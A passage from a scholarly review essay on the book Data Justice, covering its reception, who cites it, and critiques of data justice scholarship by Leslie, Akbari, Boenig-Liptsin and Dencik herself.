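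They concede in a note that their broad definition of the South could create false equivalences between very different kinds of oppression. The definition also makes their argument harder to test, because a researcher can assign almost any case of injustice to the South after the fact. The paper sets out an agenda, so it has no new fieldwork, and the case against universalism depends on particular studies, such as Chan's in Peru or Masiero and Das's work on food subsidies in India. These are enough to refute the claim that datafication is the same everywhere, but they don't show how much of what researchers have learned in Europe and North America would hold elsewhere.

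### Reform or abolition

Dencik's closing chapter concerns the reasons people give for data systems. Calvo summarises data justice as being about datafication, its results and how people justify both. Dencik concludes that demands about technology need not involve advanced uses of it, and that people's experiences need not be the same in every country.

The case for Hackney's profiling system depended on the assumption that social workers lacked information about which families were at risk. If the main problem was poverty and underfunded services, a more accurate score would have done little about it, and the just remedy might have been money. The 450 academics objected to PredPol in Los Angeles on similar grounds, rejecting the reasoning behind it as well as its results.

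Dencik's argument can help decide whether to reform a system or abolish it. Reform makes sense when a system has a sound purpose but works badly. A council that has to pay housing benefit needs some way to work out what it owes, and if its system makes mistakes, it should fix them. If the purpose is unjust, better data or closer supervision will only help the council do the wrong thing more efficiently. The argument also helps explain why abolition can disappoint. Los Angeles dropped two programs, but the police still believed that data should direct their work, and they soon had another program.

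But people disagree about which reasons are sound. A police chief may sincerely believe that patrols should go where crime is most likely, while residents of Skid Row see the same policy as a pretext for harassing them. Both sides can use Dencik's argument to identify what they disagree about, but not to decide who is right.

The Lab's proposals are also in tension with the aims of the movements it admires. The guidebook recommends community oversight of surveillance technology, but the Los Angeles coalition wants to abolish police surveillance and has campaigned against what CalArts calls "faux-oversight bureaucracy". The coalition's suspicion is reasonable, because an advisory committee can make a program look legitimate without being able to stop it. But abolition may take years, and until then residents without any oversight may not know which systems the police are using. The guidebook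 also suggests putting an option without technology to the vote, which would partly resolve the tension by letting the people affected reject a system before anyone buys it, though it would not help a minority if most of their neighbours wanted the police to watch them.

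## How scholars received, used and criticised the book

Scholars have debated data justice at length but have published little about the book *Data Justice*. The most searching criticisms concern the whole field, and some come from Dencik, one of the book's authors.

### One review and four endorsements

Dafne Calvo, who teaches digital journalism at the University of Valencia, published a two-page review of the book in September 2023, a year after it came out. Hers is the only independent review that turns up in English-language searches, though there may be more in other languages.

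Calvo praises the book's solid empirical basis, which she credits to the authors' international projects. She also thinks the chapters form a coherent whole, because the four authors share a theory as well as a plan. She raises no objections. Her praise for the evidence needs qualifying, even though the Lab has done a lot of fieldwork. Its study of automated hiring did not test hiring outcomes, and its study of Hackney could not establish whether the risk score had hurt anyone. Calvo is more cautious about the concept of data justice, which she calls a starting point for people who want to mobilise against datafication.

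The other praise came through the publisher. Perlego's table of contents lists a page headed "Praise for the Book", and the bookseller Schweitzer reproduces four endorsements. Vincent Mosco calls it "the definitive book" on the social, political and economic dimensions of data, Payal Arora "an essential handbook", and Anita Gurumurthy "an elegant addition" to existing work. Rob Kitchin predicts that it "will be the foundational text" on data and social justice. Publishers choose whom to ask and what to print, so these endorsements are better evidence of the authors' standing than of how readers judged the book. Kitchin's prediction can at least be tested by checking how often other researchers cite the book.

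### Who cites the book

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 deal with how people challenge automated decisions or repair the damage, a subject close to the book's. Only one cites the book. These are far too few to measure its influence, but they give some idea of how researchers on AI accountability use the Lab's work.

*Precision justice* (Boenig-Liptsin, 2025) cites the book in discussing the British exam results of 2020. The pandemic had stopped students from sitting the exams that decide university places, so the government calculated their grades. Its model adjusted teachers' assessments to prevent grade inflation, and lowered the grades of 39% of students. Protesters carried signs that read "Your algorithm doesn't know me". Four days after the results came out, the government let each student have the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

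Boenig-Liptsin describes three ways in which researchers have explained such injustices. Some look for bias in the model. Others stress continuity, arguing that data systems reproduce racism and colonial rule. She places the book in the third group, "disrupted justice", whose members think datafication unsettles the accepted ways of deciding what is just. She cites a passage on page 128 about how turning behaviour into data changes the terms on which people gain recognition and take part in decisions.

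This label suits the passage better than it suits the whole book. In her condensed version of the introduction, Redden argues that today's scores continue a long history of maps, censuses and official categories.

Boenig-Liptsin thinks all three explanations miss what the students were rejecting, which she calls "precision justice", the belief that an institution with enough data can work out exactly what each person deserves. The exam regulators had checked for bias and found that gaps between groups of students had not widened. A system can therefore pass a fairness test and still seem unjust to the public. The book's authors would probably agree, since Hintz wants citizens to question whether collecting data is justified at all, and Dencik's last chapter is about the reasons people give for data systems.

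The other papers use the Lab's reports and lists of cases, or nothing easily identifiable from the book's authors. Eneva and Mora-Gámez (2025), in *Civil society and the (im)possibilities of algorithmic contestation in migration governance*, studied campaign groups in Sweden and Norway through interviews, documents and online observation. They cite the Lab's study of cancelled systems when they argue that automated decisions escape public scrutiny. They also use Treré and Tiziano Bonini's typology of how activists evade, repurpose or manipulate algorithms. The "Data justice" in their reference list is the 2022 essay by Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero, which anyone counting citations by title could easily confuse with the book.

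Their findings give some independent support to the Lab's first study, which was based on only eleven interviews. Digital rights groups in Scandinavia treated surveillance as a problem for everyone and had in mind users who were comfortable with technology. Groups that helped migrants recognised the danger of automated decisions but were too busy with urgent cases to contest them. Dencik, Hintz and Cable had found a similar division among British activists in 2015.

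In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) analysed 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those who build, run or regulate AI systems. They mention the Data Harm Record among efforts to document harm, and cite a book on resistance to algorithms that Treré wrote with Bonini. They found that victories were often partial or reversible. Idaho's health and welfare department, for example, had still not fully carried out a 2017 settlement by 2026. This finding tempers the hope in Treré's chapter on social movements, and it matches events in Los Angeles.

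In this small sample, Kitchin's prediction has not come true in research on AI accountability. One reason may be that the Lab's reports are free to read and the book is not.

### Classifying harms and what follows them

Boenig-Liptsin divides harms more simply than Redden does, into *allocative* harm, which concerns what a person does or does not get, and *representational* harm, which concerns how data stands in for the person. Losing Medicaid because of a faulty system is an allocative harm. The American Express customer suffered both kinds, since the company judged him by other shoppers' debts instead of his own record and then downgraded him. The Ashley Madison data breach does not fit easily into either category.

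Redden's list is therefore broader, but the simpler division separates complaints that her headings combine. For example, a student could get the right exam grade and still object to how the model produced it.

Neither scheme covers responses to harm. The fourth paper, *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), classifies them, though it does not cite the book. It uses 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of controversies over AI and automation. Xiao and colleagues developed the categories by hand, then used a language model to apply them to all the incidents. On a test sample, the model agreed with human coders about the type of response 87% of the time.

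| Kind of response | Examples | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Protests, company statements | 54% |
| Attribution | Investigations, lawsuits | 47% |
| Remedy | Fines, compensation | 15% |
| Reform | Redesign, withdrawal, new laws | 28% |

An incident could prompt several responses, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Affected users appeared mainly in protests and lawsuits, and rarely helped decide on a remedy.

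Only 4% of incidents led anyone to discontinue a product or feature. The Lab could not calculate such a figure because it studied only systems that agencies had already dropped or banned. The 4% figure suggests that cancellation is unusual, though the comparison is rough because companies caused most of the harm in the repository, while the Lab studied public bodies. If the Data Harm Record tracked responses in the same way, it could show which types of harm usually go unrepaired.

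### Colonial history and non-Western thought

In April 2022, five months before the book appeared, the Alan Turing Institute published *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, a review of data justice research by Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022). They call the Lab's work "pathbreaking" but think the field's first wave had two serious limitations. They draw both criticisms partly from other scholars.

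Leslie and colleagues warn that the emphasis on political economy can hide older forms of domination based on race and empire. Political economy here means how companies profit from data and how states use it to watch and sort people. For example, a researcher who studies how a company profits from selling a government software that ranks visa applicants will learn why the company built it, but may never ask why officials already trusted some nationalities more than others.

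The other limitation is that European and North American academics defined both the problems and the possible remedies. Leslie and colleagues wanted the field to draw on ideas of justice from elsewhere, such as Buddhist, Confucian and Indigenous thought, and Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are persons through their relations with others. They also wanted poorer countries to have a real say in the rules for global data markets, where the cost of computing infrastructure shuts many of them out. They admitted that their review, begun in a Western institution, risked repeating the North-South division it criticised.

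Chapter 3 of the book partly answers the second criticism. In it, Treré rejects data universalism, and Calvo thinks the chapter's openness to other traditions could help people imagine the relation between technology and society differently. But the chapter can reject a universal account of how people experience data without using a non-Western account of what justice requires. Treré's work with Milan tends to describe what people do with data, whereas Leslie and colleagues also want other philosophies to help set the standard researchers use to judge it.

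The chapter on de-westernization does less to answer the criticism about political economy. The book opens with capitalism, and Calvo praises it for making political economy central to its argument. According to the publisher's description, the book also discusses "data colonialism", and Redden's history of censuses and categories covers administrative control as well as profit. But Leslie and colleagues want colonial and racial history to inform the whole analysis, which a single chapter cannot ensure.

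The Lab's evidence is harder to defend on this point than its theory. All 61 systems in its study of cancellations were in North America, Europe, Australia or New Zealand. Cancelled systems may be easier to document in countries with freedom of information laws and an active press. Even so, the Lab's best evidence about why governments abandon automation comes from the regions that Treré thinks scholars too often treat as typical.

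### People who can neither leave nor complain

Akbari (2024), in *The politics of data justice*, objects to the faith that data justice projects in general place in participation. She argues that many of them offer the choice the economist Albert Hirschman described in 1970 between *exit*, leaving an organisation that serves you badly, and *voice*, staying and complaining. Both assume that a person is free to choose and that someone will listen. Akbari points out that researchers have said little about what participation could mean under an authoritarian government.

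A refugee who must give fingerprints to receive food, for instance, cannot realistically refuse, and may have no official to complain to. The Lab's guidebook on citizens' juries would help little, because it is for public officials who want to involve the public. Hintz's chapters are about citizenship, which a refugee may not have. The Scandinavian study suggests that the problem also arises in democracies, because the public that digital rights groups there had in mind did not include the migrants.

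Akbari also finds the language of digital harms, privacy and data protection inadequate. She treats dehumanisation as integral to datafication. Her concern is that a system may not treat someone as fully human in the first place, whereas a list of harms usually starts with a person whom the system then injures. She draws on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who wanted education to help oppressed people recover their humanity, and suggests that training in digital skills could do the same.

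Redden's chapter on governance comes close to this idea, since "symbolic violence" is also about labels that lower a person's standing, so Akbari's objection applies less to the book than it would to the six headings of the Data Harm Record. Akbari's claim may also be too broad. Indigenous groups have mapped their own land and Argentine feminists built an index of sexist violence, in both cases using data to make others take them seriously. This is hard to explain if datafication always dehumanises.

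### Dencik's case for collective data justice

Dencik and her co-authors deliberately left the meaning of data justice open. In a 2025 article, Dencik describes how others have since defined it. She returns to Nancy Fraser's questions about the what, who and how of justice, and asks how powerful groups in Europe have answered them for data. Fraser calls disagreement over all three questions "abnormal justice" and associates it with upheavals such as globalisation.

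Dencik argues that European policymakers want to create a common digital market and then correct its failings. The General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives individuals rights over data about themselves. In Fraser's terms, the "who" is a single person and the "what" is that person's data. The AI Act grades systems by risk, but she thinks policymakers treat the risks mainly as technical faults, such as opacity or biased data. Impact assessments and better data then seem sufficient, and they reassure investors and the public while the market grows.

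Technology companies responded with ethics codes and methods for removing bias. This let engineers decide what justice meant and how to achieve it, often without involving the communities their systems affected. A code may require a programmer to test a model for bias but not cover whether the company should sell it to the police. Dencik adds that companies removed ethics teams that interfered with commercial interests.

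Many civil society groups also adopted the language of individual rights. Trade unions sought rights over workers' data, and digital rights organisations tended to put privacy and free expression ahead of racism and poverty. Dencik accepts that these efforts brought concerns about data into the mainstream, but she worries that they also make harmful systems look legitimate, as she and her co-authors had feared in 2019.

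Dencik devotes one sentence to the wider debate about AI, reporting that "some see" the industry's agenda benefiting from a shift in attention towards possible future scenarios and away from actual harm and existing power. She cites a newspaper interview with Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. Talk of future dangers could distract people from present ones, but it could also increase support for regulating the industry. Dencik offers no evidence on which effect is larger.

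As an alternative, Dencik turns to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, and her article takes its title from his *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). John Rawls had applied his principles of justice to a society's main public institutions. Cohen replied that justice concerns relationships throughout society, so our duties to others extend into private life. Following his socialist tradition, Dencik distrusts rights that treat people as isolated competitors, and she asks who exploits whom. For data, this means asking who has the power to collect and use it and who can only supply it.

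She takes from feminist theory the idea that justice involves more than distributing goods. Iris Marion Young studied the social structures that limit people's choices, and Fraser added cultural recognition and political representation to economic distribution. In the case of the Arkansas care algorithm, restoring the lost hours would correct the distribution, but disabled people might still have no say in how the state assesses their needs.

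Dencik takes her most practical argument from the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen. Data about one person often reveals something about others. A driver who shares her journeys with an insurer, for example, helps it set prices for drivers who refused. Her consent cannot settle whether the insurer should do this, so Viljoen wants democratic institutions to weigh the interests of everyone affected. Dencik points to workplaces in Germany and Sweden, where research suggests that works councils or laws on shared decision-making help employees deal with data systems. She also cites the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's "algorithmic ecology", a method of tracing an algorithm to the institutions and beliefs behind it in order to dismantle them.

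Viljoen's point is a good reason to make some decisions about data collectively. Cohen contributes less than the title suggests. He disagreed with Rawls about whether justice applies to personal conduct, but works councils and public control of data are institutions, which a follower of Rawls could support. The contrast between rights and collective power is also weaker than it looks. Campaigners defeated SyRI by invoking the right to private life, and German works councils are powerful because the law gives them rights. Dencik concedes that some socialists accept rights that serve human needs.

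Her account of Europe rests on selected examples, which show that individual and market versions of data justice are common in policy, industry and activism, but not how far these versions outweigh collective ones. Most of the theorists she relies on made their careers in Europe or North America, so her collective version would still be open to the objection Leslie and colleagues raised in 2022.
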